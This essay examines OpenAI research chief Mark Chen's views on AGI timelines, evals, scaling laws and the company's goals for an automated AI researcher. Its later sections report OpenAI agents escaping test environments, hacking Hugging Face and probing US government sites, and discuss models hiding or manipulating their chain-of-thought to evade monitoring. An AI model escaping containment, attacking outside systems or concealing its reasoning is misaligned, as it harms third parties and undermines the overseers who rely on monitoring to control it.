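# Mark Chen on progress toward AGI and the automation of AI research

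## Chen's role and OpenAI's research goals for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, announced two goals in October 2025 for automating its own research. The first was to have an "automated research intern", an AI system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, by September 2026. The company announced that month that it had met this goal by its own metrics, according to the business magazine Fortune (2026). The second goal, which still stands, is to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This system would work autonomously on AI research for much longer stretches than the intern.

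Mark Chen is OpenAI's chief research officer and runs its research with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Chen's views on the pace of AI progress matter because he sees results before the company publishes them and can act on what he believes, since he and Pachocki decide which projects get computing power. Chen is also an interested party because part of his job is to deliver what the company has promised.

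### Chen's work at OpenAI

After a degree at MIT, Chen spent several years in high-frequency trading. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview, he said the match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol led him to switch to AI. He then taught himself the field by trying to reproduce a well-known result, a neural network that played Atari games at a superhuman level. He joined OpenAI in 2018, when, as he recalls, it had closer to 20 people than 50.

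Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced Chen's "expanded role as Chief Research Officer" on 24 March 2025 in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025). Chen was to drive scientific progress, advance both capability and safety, and tie research more closely to products. He may have started in January, the date SiliconANGLE (2025) found on his LinkedIn profile.

The part of Chen's job that bears most on the two goals is dividing up computing power, or compute. AI research needs large numbers of specialised chips, and Chen told Core Memory that researchers get creative with "backroom deals" to obtain them. Every one to two months, he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. OpenAI had about 500 research staff at the time. Chen wanted them to learn the company's priorities both from what its leaders said and from where the compute went,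 and he said turning projects down was the hardest part. He also said that exploratory research, the search for the next basic method, uses more compute than training the models themselves, which he thought would surprise most people.

These allocations can change quickly. In mid-2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In a late September interview with *MIT Technology Review*, summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), Chen described the recent breaches as accidents that happened on his watch during tests of experimental models. He said that OpenAI had since moved 5% to 10% of its compute away from training.

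### Basic terms

OpenAI first trains a model to predict a very large body of text and other data, a stage called pretraining. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks and the training process rewards good results. OpenAI used RL to build its "reasoning models", which work through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Chen recalled this as a "very unpopular bet" at the time, because the existing methods were working well and few people saw a reason to invest in anything else. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the researchers first saw results that gave them confidence in this approach in mid-2023.

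An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is the one its researchers use most in their own work. An agent's ability can be measured by its task horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with little help. Length here means how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent takes. For example, Pachocki says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* that AI now gets through experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. By this measure, that is a one-week task. A horizon means little without a success rate, since a model that completes one such task in ten is far less useful than a model that completes nine.

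Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed definition, so what it means to claim that AGI is near depends heavily on who is making the claim. An automated AI researcher need not be AGI, because AI research is only one occupation. It suits current training methods better than most occupations do, because so much of it consists of writing code and running experiments whose results a computer can check.

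The two ideas are connected by recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. If automated researchers could do most of that work, progress toward AGI would depend less on how many human researchers a company employs and more on how much compute it has. OpenAI has been careful about how fast this would go. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes research as a chain of jobs that includes thinking of an improvement, writing the tests that judge it, building the infrastructure to try it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fitting the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any one of these can hold up all the others. Faster coding therefore speeds up the whole process only until something harder to automate becomes the bottleneck. OpenAI also admitted in the post that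 it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely with aligned systems, meaning systems that pursue what people intend and act on sound values.

### How the goals became public

OpenAI's leaders discussed an automated researcher before they set a date for it. On 25 September 2025, Chen and Pachocki appeared on a podcast by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The summary of the episode, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), lists among its topics "the bigger bet: an automated researcher" that could generate new ideas with real economic impact.

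The dates came a month later, in a livestream by Altman and Pachocki on 28 October 2025. Press accounts differ on which of them announced the dates. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* and Harvey's (2025) *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* credit both dates to Altman. The Decoder reports that Pachocki presented them as part of a research roadmap, and The Information also attributes them to him. Most likely, each man gave both dates. None of these accounts attributes either date to Chen, though his organisation was as responsible for the goals as Pachocki's.

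Both speakers qualified the announcement. Pachocki said that the proposed system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". Altman said of the intern, "we think it is plausible", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a written recap of the livestream, he warned that OpenAI "may totally fail" at the goal. He published it anyway because he thought the possible effects were large enough for the public to have an interest in knowing.

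Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 March that OpenAI now called the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. The project would combine several lines of the company's research, including reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The intern would be a precursor to the system planned for 2028, in which many agents would work together on problems too large or complex for people, in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and even business and policy. Pachocki described that system as "a whole research lab in a data center" and called Codex a very early version of it. Doug Downey, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI with no connection to OpenAI, told Heaven that the success of coding agents largely explained the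 excitement about such systems, but he was unsure whether that success would carry over to the rest of science.

### The two milestones side by side

| | Automated research intern | Automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Target date | September 2026 | March 2028 |
| Task length | Some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Whole research projects, with no stated length |
| Who chooses the question | A person, who hands over a well-defined task | People set the goals, and the system runs the project |
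| Human steering | Direction | Supervision |

About six months before the September deadline, the host of the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know that it had reached intern level. According to the transcript Chiang published in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work mostly autonomously and how specific its instructions have to be. He did not expect that anyone in 2026 could simply tell a system to improve a model's capabilities or solve alignment, though he thought that might come "at some point". But he thought a researcher with a particular idea for improving a model, or for running an evaluation differently, could hand that idea to a system, and that OpenAI mostly had the pieces for this and needed to put them together.

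The two differences are linked, as Pachocki argued later in the same interview. Suppose that anyone can check a proposed solution to a mathematical problem, but that finding one takes a year. Being able to check the solution doesn't help anyone decide what to do on the first day. Even a precise task becomes open-ended when it takes that long, because whoever works on it has to judge whether unfinished work is any good. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. To get from tasks of a few days to whole projects, OpenAI has to teach its models to evaluate partial progress, which Pachocki called a research challenge, though one he was optimistic about. If he is right, going from intern to researcher will take more than running the same agents for longer.

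OpenAI's wording has also shifted over time. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, the goal for 2028 was a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run independent research projects. In March 2026 the goal covered most of science and some of politics. By September 2026 OpenAI was describing an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, a narrower subject with less independence. The intern's independence was also reduced. Heaven's article described it as taking on a small number of specific research problems "by itself", whereas OpenAI's September definition has it working "under human direction". Some of these differences may exist only because a journalist was paraphrasing and OpenAI was choosing its words carefully. The length of the tasks did not change, since Pachocki was already speaking in March of tasks that would take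 a person a few days.

OpenAI published its final definition of the intern in the same post in which it declared the goal met, and the definition is easy to satisfy. It requires that some of the tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it sets no success rate for those tasks and no limit on how often a person may step in. OpenAI openly said that its staff still set priorities, choose which ideas and findings to pursue, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People therefore still choose all the research questions. The 2028 goal would give some of that choice to the system, but OpenAI has not specified how much, so two observers could disagree in March 2028 about whether the same system qualifies.

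### What a company target is evidence of

The goal for 2028 is good evidence of what OpenAI intends to work on in 2027 and where its resources will go. Chen and Pachocki rank the company's projects, and compute is allocated according to that ranking. A project that serves the "North Star" has a strong claim to a high rank. OpenAI announced the dates together with a plan for $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, which also suggests that it will put resources into the goal.

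It is much weaker evidence of what will happen. The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction", but only the dates were specific. A useful forecast includes a probability, so that others can later check whether the forecaster's 70% events happen about 70% of the time. "Plausible" and "may totally fail" are not probabilities, and someone who thought the chance of success was 20% could have used both phrases, as could someone who thought it was 80%. Also, some companies pick a date they expect to meet, while others pick one slightly earlier than they expect to meet to make their staff hurry, and an outsider cannot easily tell which a company has done.

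The outcome of the intern goal is also weak evidence about the odds for 2028. It is a single case, OpenAI judged it by its own measurements, and the next goal is harder in the ways that Pachocki described. A company can also make itself more likely to meet a target by moving people and chips toward it as the date approaches, or by interpreting the goal generously. So when Chen repeats one of the company's dates, he is describing a plan that he helps to run. He shows his own judgement only when he goes further and says how near or how likely something is.

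## What Chen says about progress toward AGI

Chen does not seem to have defined AGI in public. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. In his interviews from June 2025 to June 2026, Chen relied on looser signs that AGI was getting closer: models that make new discoveries, produce economically relevant results and stay on track through long tasks. Ultimately, he hoped for models that could keep research going by themselves.

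Chen came closest to defining AGI in June 2025, on episode 7 of *Tech Unheard*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm hosted by its chief executive, Rene Haas. Asked what he meant by people who were "AGI skeptical", Chen said they doubted that AI would "fundamentally transform the shape of the economy in five years". Later Haas suggested that AGI partly meant being able to learn and invent without having seen all the data, and Chen replied "Absolutely". These are different standards, because an AI system could transform the economy even if it needed far more data than a person to learn anything.

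The definition also affects whether AGI needs robots. In a talk to guests of the venture capital firm Anti Fund, Chen said that a lot of economic value is in physical labour but almost all intellectual work is digital, and that OpenAI wanted to "crush the digital task first" (Woo, 2025, *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit*). A system that could do only digital work might not meet the charter's definition, depending on how much of the economy is physical. But as Scientific American notes, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became clear that machines would remain poor at handling objects. When Chen says AGI is near, he most likely means AI that can do the work people do at a computer.

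### Contests as a sign of research ability

Chen takes programming contests more seriously than most people in AI do. He has written contest problems and helps coach the US team for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where high school students get five hours on each of two days to solve three problems.

Chen's case for contests is that their problems require more than recognising patterns. He told Arm that people who write contest problems avoid any that fit a known technique, because all the contestants would know how to solve them. AI models are commonly thought to solve a problem only if it resembles one they have seen, but they did better on contest problems than Chen expected. This led him to the "slightly controversial claim" that they are "better at invention than we think". He gave Core Memory the example of a problem from a recent IOI that was so unlike any standard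 type that he didn't think the models would solve it at all, but it turned out to be one of the easier ones for them.

OpenAI tracked contest results while it developed its reasoning models. Chen remembered the meeting where a model's score passed his own, and said the models overtook Pachocki, the stronger competitor, within another month or two. In one year, the models went from about hundredth place to the top five in the world.

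In the September 2025 podcast by Pachocki and colleagues, the two research heads called contests "real world markers for success in future research", because many of the best researchers did well in them when they were young. (The published transcript labels both men as Chen, so most remarks from that conversation can only be credited to the pair.) This argument is weaker than the one about how contest problems are written, because a model trained on thousands of contest problems can win a medal without the persistence and curiosity that teenage medalists usually have and that also help in research.

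Even the better argument covers only part of research, because in a contest someone else has chosen the problem, a solution exists, and a judge can check it right away. Chen acknowledged this gap to Haas, saying that models respond to tasks, whereas ideally they would also propose them and have some taste about which ones are worth doing. But he also thought that people overrate how original most invention is. In his experience, many good results in mathematics come from a geometer and an algebraist connecting patterns that each had found in their own field. If so, a model trained on a wide range of work in both fields could do much of what people call invention. Chen's view of how mathematicians get results was an impression from years around them, and he offered no measurements.

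Apart from contest results, Chen's favourite evidence was a story about a physicist, which he told at the Anti Fund summit and again, in more detail, to Core Memory. A few days after the launch of GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that spends longer on each answer, he challenged the physicist, a friend who had found earlier models "cute" but not very useful, to try something ambitious. The friend gave it his latest paper. The model "thought for 30 minutes and just got it", and Chen called it an "inflection point in frontier research". He did not explain in either telling what the model had to work out. If it reproduced a result that the physicist already had, it passed a hard test but did not discover anything. Chen expected such moments to become more common in mathematics and the sciences, and by June 2026 he was saying that new theorems found by models no longer surprised anyone.

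### The "evals crisis"

An eval is a test of what a model can do, and a benchmark is an eval that many developers share. Pachocki and colleagues explained why these tests had become less informative. In the years of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, developers trained a model on a lot of text and then used benchmarks to see how well its general ability carried over to particular tasks. With reinforcement learning, they can train a model to be an expert in one domain, and a high score in that domain is then much weaker evidence of its ability in others. Pachocki and colleagues thought OpenAI had a "deficit" of great evaluations, and that the next ones should involve actual discoveries and "actual movement on things that are economically relevant".

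By the June interview in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen was calling it an "evals crisis". He described two problems. One is saturation, where models all score near the top of the best-known tests, such as the SAT, so the tests no longer separate good models from better ones. The other is overfitting, which OpenAI's staff call "benchmaxing". A developer finds problems very similar to those in a benchmark and trains heavily on them, so the score rises much more than the ability it is meant to measure.

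A puzzle that Chen liked to give to new models shows why it matters to keep test questions secret. The task is to generate a random whole number from 0 to 41, with every number equally likely, using only generators that do the same for ranges whose size is a prime number below 42. The aim is to call these generators as few times as possible on average. Three calls are enough, since 42 is 2 × 3 × 7, but two are almost always enough. Two draws from the generator for 41 give 41 × 41 = 1,681 equally likely outcomes, and 1,680 of these divide evenly among the 42 numbers. Only the remaining outcome forces a fresh start, so the average is barely above two calls. The difficulty lies in finding the best scheme. In December 2025 Chen said that models got close but that he hadn't seen one fully solve it. He hesitated to describe the puzzle to Core Memory because a model might then be trained on it,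 but did so.

Chen's remedies in 2026 were to keep writing new evals, to use a representative mixture of them, and to have outside organisations build some of the hardest ones in mathematics and science. Codex helped because it let one person put together a good eval very quickly. OpenAI also learned how long a task its models could handle by watching where they failed in ordinary use. Within the company, Chen favoured keeping the people who write evals apart from the people who train models, so that the eval writers have every reason to make the tests hard. This separation is only partial, because Chen and Pachocki are in charge of the models and, Chen said, also steer the choice of evals.

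In 2025, the pair preferred to measure progress by how long a model could work by itself. With high school contests nearly mastered, they estimated that models could do "maybe on the order of one to five hours of reasoning" and wanted to extend this by improving the models' planning and memory. It isn't clear whether they meant hours of the model's time or a person's. Either way, the estimate came from contests, whose problems are much more neatly defined than laboratory work.

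### From "vibe researching" to self-sustained research

"Vibe coding" means writing software by telling a model what you want and letting it write the code. In the conversation with Pachocki and colleagues, one of the two research heads, probably Chen, recalled high school students who saw this as the normal way to program and found it strange to do the mechanical part by hand. He added, "The future hopefully will be vibe researching". The speaker also said in that answer that AlphaGo was the reason he started working on AI, which Chen has said about himself.

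In this analogy a person is still in charge, because someone who is vibe coding decides what the program should do and whether the result is good. A vibe researcher would presumably choose the question and judge the answer. Nine months later Chen went further, telling Latent Space that models were getting closer to coming up with more of the innovations themselves and doing "self-sustained research", which he described as one of the big goals for OpenAI's research.

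### The argument of June 2026

Chen made the argument in pieces over the course of the interview. Put together, it has three steps:

1. Scaling laws have held for almost ten orders of magnitude, and there is no reason for them to stop.
2. As models become more capable, they will produce more of the innovations in AI research.
3. So there is only a small window left in which big new research bets by people can matter.

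Scaling laws are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. Ten orders of magnitude is a factor of ten billion. Chen was answering people who say that "pre-training is dead". He replied that critics had repeatedly predicted that some bottleneck would end scaling, and that each time better engineering or a new research insight had overcome it.

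The record is impressive but easy to overinterpret. Scaling laws are usually power laws, in which the error is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated an exponent of about −0.05. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The same formula gives the other rows below.

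| Increase in compute | Error that remains | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 11% |
| 100 times | 79% | 21% |
| 1 million times | 50% | 50% |
| 10 billion times | 32% | 68% |

Newer models may follow a different exponent, but no exponent can date AGI by itself, for two reasons.

Compute grows only if someone pays for it. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel accepts that scaling laws give some scientific basis for expecting much better models, but says that scaling needs exponential investment. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training costs rise about fivefold a year. At that rate, spending grows tenfold in about 17 months, which under the old exponent cuts the loss by another 11%. The scaling laws don't predict how long companies can keep paying for this growth.

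No one knows what level of prediction error corresponds to AGI, either. A year earlier, Chen told Arm that researchers could predict how accurately a model of a given size would predict text, but not what it would be able to do. It wasn't obvious beforehand that GPT-2's accuracy would produce coherent paragraphs, or that GPT-3's would let it pick up a new task from a few examples. If capabilities appear unpredictably along a smooth curve, then extending the curve doesn't show when the next one will come, and it could come earlier than expected as easily as later.

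The argument's first two steps are also in tension. Chen says scaling continued because people kept finding ways around the obstacles, and he told Haas that better algorithms had contributed slightly more to progress than additional compute. The trend therefore depends on a steady supply of ideas. In the same interview, Haas asked what the industry most lacked other than chips, and Chen answered researchers and ideas. If models begin to supply the ideas, this shortage goes away and the trend could speed up. Otherwise, the trend depends on people continuing to find them.

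Chen's evidence that models could do this is that they surpassed him in contests, impressed physicists and proved new theorems. In 2025 he said they lacked the ability to choose what to work on, and he still saw that gap a year later. According to Summify's *Cooking with OpenAI’s Research Chief*, an online summary of the June interview, he said models increasingly do the implementation, which makes people who can think of many ideas more valuable. He thought models lacked taste for now but might eventually develop it. This is hard to reconcile with the small window, because a big human idea can still matter as long as people have to supply the ideas. The window closes only when models get better at judging ideas, and Chen did not say when he expected that.

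Chen seems to act on the belief. In December 2025 he was ranking about 300 projects, and by June he spoke of tying "three to five bets" from each part of the research organisation into the main roadmap and giving them large amounts of compute. Someone who thinks time is short would be expected to do this, but so would a company without enough chips. At the Anti Fund summit, Chen said he could use three times as much compute immediately and ten times as much within about two weeks.

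### Whether AGI needs more breakthroughs

The host of Latent Space asked Chen about some researchers' view that AGI needs two or three more breakthroughs, such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training). Chen said he didn't know what he would count as a breakthrough, but that there were "many shots on goal" and he was "pretty sure it'll work".

The "shots on goal" argument is sound if one success is enough. Suppose OpenAI has five independent approaches to a problem, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But if AGI requires solutions to three separate problems, each with an 83% chance, the chance of getting all three is only about 57%. It would be lower still if the five approaches tended to fail for the same reason. These numbers are made up, but they show that Chen's confidence should depend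 heavily on how many separate things still have to go right, a question he set aside.

Chen spoke more openly about what current models do badly. He said reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers, so it works less well for subjective tasks such as creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely about the same piece and there is no clear result to reward. He said many people were working on this.

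Models also lack context that a person in the same job would have. Chen thought this explained much of the "jagged frontier", the pattern in which a model solves olympiad problems but fails at mundane tasks. He retold a story in which a researcher complained to Pachocki about having an army of "really dumb" gold medalists.

The most serious limit for an automated researcher is that models are poor at learning lessons from one task and applying them to the next, which Chen said comes very naturally to people. A research project that lasts months consists largely of such lessons. This ability sounds a lot like continual learning, which he declined a few minutes later to call a necessary breakthrough. He may have thought ordinary engineering would be enough. The simplest approach is to enlarge the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, though he warned that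 doing this is different from doing it well. Another is "compaction", in which a coding agent condenses its insights and the state of its work so it can continue without rereading everything.

### How soon is "soon"?

Chen has given very few dates. The "five years" he mentioned to Arm in June 2025 was part of a question that separates believers from sceptics, and although he clearly sided with the believers, he did not present it as a forecast. At the Anti Fund summit in September he said that most people "don't know what's coming" and that markets had not priced it in, but again gave no date. He was more specific when asked about affordable household robots, guessing, according to Woo, that they might be about two years away in some parts of the world. Later that month an interviewer asked the two research heads what the next one to five years would bring. Pachocki and colleagues report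 that the two described the goal of an automated researcher but gave no year for it.

Chen used the word "soon" in June 2026, but only as part of a question to the host: "Hopefully you feel like AGI is coming soon, right?" He did not say how long the small window was either. If he was thinking of OpenAI's goal for March 2028, the window was about 21 months long at the time, but that is the company's target date, and he did not say how likely he thought OpenAI was to meet it.

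## How Chen's position compares with Altman's and Pachocki's

Chen, Altman and Pachocki all want OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher. They differ most on what should constrain that work. By the end of 2026, Pachocki was calling for industry-wide limits, and Altman wanted governments to cap the intelligence of models. Chen, in an interview at the end of September, stressed that OpenAI would keep its models close to the most capable in the industry. The three sound further apart than they are on what AGI means and when it will come, because they use the terms loosely and spoke at different points in an eventful year.

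### What AGI means

Altman uses the term "AGI" more freely than Chen or Pachocki. In August 2026 he told *Time* that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that it could call AGI, according to Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026). *Time* published its interviews with the company's leaders as Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). Altman's forecast is hard to get wrong because a company can call a system AGI whenever it likes.

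Altman uses "singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, even more loosely. In July he said on the YouTube show Relentless that humanity had already entered it (茄子, 2026, *奥尔特曼最新访谈*). In December he said on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The two statements can't both be literally true. But in July he had also described progress as a continuous exponential curve with no single moment of ignition, and a singularity on such a curve would have no definite starting date.

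This is a good reason to set a dated research goal instead of arguing about the word AGI. OpenAI can miss its March 2028 goal, and Altman admitted that it might when he published the goal. But the advantage is smaller if OpenAI also decides what counts as an automated researcher, as it did with the intern.

Pachocki puts little weight on AGI as a threshold. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI does not have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous, since "it just needs to surpass enough of them". A model that is better than any person at breaking into computers could do great harm even if it were mediocre at everything else, so a safety rule that applied only once a system was AGI would apply too late. He also thinks it is getting harder to know how capable the models are, partly because current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others. Chen's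 complaint about an "evals crisis" is similar, but Chen was worried about measuring progress, while Pachocki was worried about controlling it.

Altman and Pachocki also use AGI for something much more modest. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they published a joint plan, *Built to benefit everyone*, with three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". A personal AGI sounds like a very good assistant rather than the charter's system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

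By September, Pachocki was calling the three goals OpenAI's "north stars" and had reworded the first, which had been to build an automated researcher. It was now to navigate the next period of AI progress by building that researcher, working with it on alignment, and finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

OpenAI published his essay on the same day as its report on research acceleration, and both discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI) at length. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he thought RSI was "their new AGI". RSI is a somewhat better term for this purpose, because outsiders could at least ask what share of the research AI is doing. OpenAI argued that it and other companies should have to track their progress toward RSI publicly, but it wrote of "full RSI" without saying how much of the work AI would have to do to reach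 it.

### When it will come

| Date | Speaker | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Chen | AGI "soon", with a small window left for big human research bets |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | By March 2028, AI may be doing a considerable part of OpenAI's research alongside its staff |
| August 2026 | Altman | By the end of 2026, an internal system that OpenAI could call AGI |
| September 2026 | Pachocki | In the next few years, jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, if AI development continues on its current path |
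| December 2026 | Altman | The "eve of the singularity", with no confident prediction about 2029 |

Altman's August forecast is the only date for AGI in the table. When he spoke in December, that date was less than four weeks away, and Sanders's account of the interview includes no claim that OpenAI had AGI. His refusal to predict what 2029 will look like does not contradict the earlier forecast, because if models become much smarter than people within months, it gets harder to say what they will have done three years later.

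The June plan describes the 2028 goal more modestly than OpenAI had before. According to 新智元's summary, AI systems may by then be doing a considerable part of the research alongside OpenAI's staff. A large number of interns could perhaps meet that goal. The original goal was for one system to run whole projects, which requires judging unfinished work, something Pachocki considers an open research problem.

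Pachocki writes that internal results give him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could be sustained into RSI. The word "could" is important because the essay goes on to argue that people should decide whether to let this happen. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the results he relies on. Chen's "small window" claim has the same weakness, though he at least gave his reasons.

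The two research heads also explain past progress somewhat differently. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", because researchers with more compute tend to find more of them. Chen has said that better algorithms contributed slightly more than additional compute. Both can be right if discovering good algorithms takes a lot of compute. Pachocki's view still suggests that the supply of chips is the best guide to when an automated researcher will arrive, while Chen's suggests that who or what supplies the ideas also matters a lot.

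Altman has become more cautious about how quickly AI will change the economy. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected AI to reshape the software industry quickly. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, he admitted he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He gave himself as an example, saying that he has Codex but still opens his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list as he has for twenty years.

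That is a problem for Chen's test of whether someone believes in AGI, which in June 2025 amounted to whether they expected AI to transform the economy by mid-2030. OpenAI could build its automated researcher on time and Chen could still be wrong about the economy if companies are slow to change how they buy software and organise work.

### Whether development should slow

Pachocki has made the fullest argument for slowing down. He starts from the fact that nobody designs a large model in detail. Training produces a system too complex to describe fully, and the result sometimes surprises OpenAI's researchers. They also have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. That makes checking a model's behaviour at least as important as training it to behave well.

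OpenAI's main method for this is chain-of-thought monitoring, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company rewards the outcome and tries not to train the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions in it. Pachocki says this monitoring is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing any out.

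He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He thinks the best argument against slowing down is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He accepts this argument but doesn't think it excuses racing ahead.

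Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The metric fits his concerns because it tracks the improvements in pretraining that make a model's written reasoning less informative.

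It would be a crude limit, however. Chen has pointed out that researchers can forecast how accurately a model will predict text but not what it will be able to do. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. And developers would have to agree on which text to use and keep it out of training, for the same reason Chen hesitated to give away his puzzle.

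Chen set out his position in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, given while OpenAI was disclosing a series of incidents in which its agents had acted outside their set limits, and published on 30 September. According to Newsroom America's summary, Chen said that OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier and that it aimed to set a norm for the industry. The *MIT Technology Review* headline quoted him as saying, "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot". He argued that the world must prepare for deliberately misaligned open-source models as capable as OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI's continued existence matters because the company cares deeply about alignment.

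Chen's position is closer to Pachocki's than it sounds. Pachocki also wants OpenAI at the frontier, and says this is why the company directs its research toward recursive self-improvement (RSI). Both men say AI is needed for defence, and both want the other labs to slow down too. If they did, OpenAI could follow both men's advice.

The difference between Chen and Pachocki would appear if a rival kept scaling while OpenAI held back. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and Chen says it won't fall far behind. OpenAI can't promise both without limit, and neither man has said how many months behind would be too many. Some of the contrast comes from their roles and audiences. A journalist was asking Chen about security failures in the organisation he runs, while Pachocki was writing an essay meant to persuade governments and other labs. But what OpenAI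 would do alone is a substantive question, and it remains open.

Chen also said he does not believe humanity must accept a probability of existential risk. He may have meant that the risk can be removed, or that nobody should tolerate it. The second reading would be a strong argument for slowing down, but nothing else in the summary suggests he was making one.

### What OpenAI has done so far

Chen said in the interview that the 5% to 10% of compute OpenAI took away from training went to safety work, including monitoring. He also said that OpenAI now monitors all training runs, where it previously concentrated on deployed models. The company's written rule in August was narrower. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring was mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, on models at least as capable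 as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have extended the rule in the six weeks before the interview, or Chen may have simplified it.

According to the same post, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. Chen's figure of 5% to 10% is a share of OpenAI's total compute, so the two figures do not conflict. Monitoring alone would account for Chen's figure if between a quarter and half of the company's compute went to running monitored models.

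OpenAI has also paused some of its training twice. The summer pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, while OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Other research continued or resumed under tighter controls. On 18 August, after the pause had ended, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that the model would behave well.

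The best-known figures about this period cover the days just after the pause. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, its most capable upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

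These percentages imply that the other models started with roughly 2.9 times as many chips as Astra, since a 17.2% rise in their chips replaced 85% of Astra's 59.2% fall (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2 ≈ 2.9). Astra therefore had about a quarter of the total beforehand, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI slowed work on one class of models, but its researchers found other uses for nearly all the freed chips. Some of those uses may be safer, but a lab could restrict its most dangerous model and still progress toward an automated researcher at close to full speed. OpenAI similarly concluded that debates about the pace of AI should also consider what happens to compute freed by new controls.

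The second pause became public in late September. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI said it would resume training its latest models only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after barring internet access and having teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed.

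Sources disagree on how long this pause lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days, which would put its start around 20 September. Condon dates the decision to 25 September, which would make the pause six days long. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. If voluntary slowdowns are to become the norm, as Chen and Pachocki both want, other labs will need to know sooner when one begins or ends.

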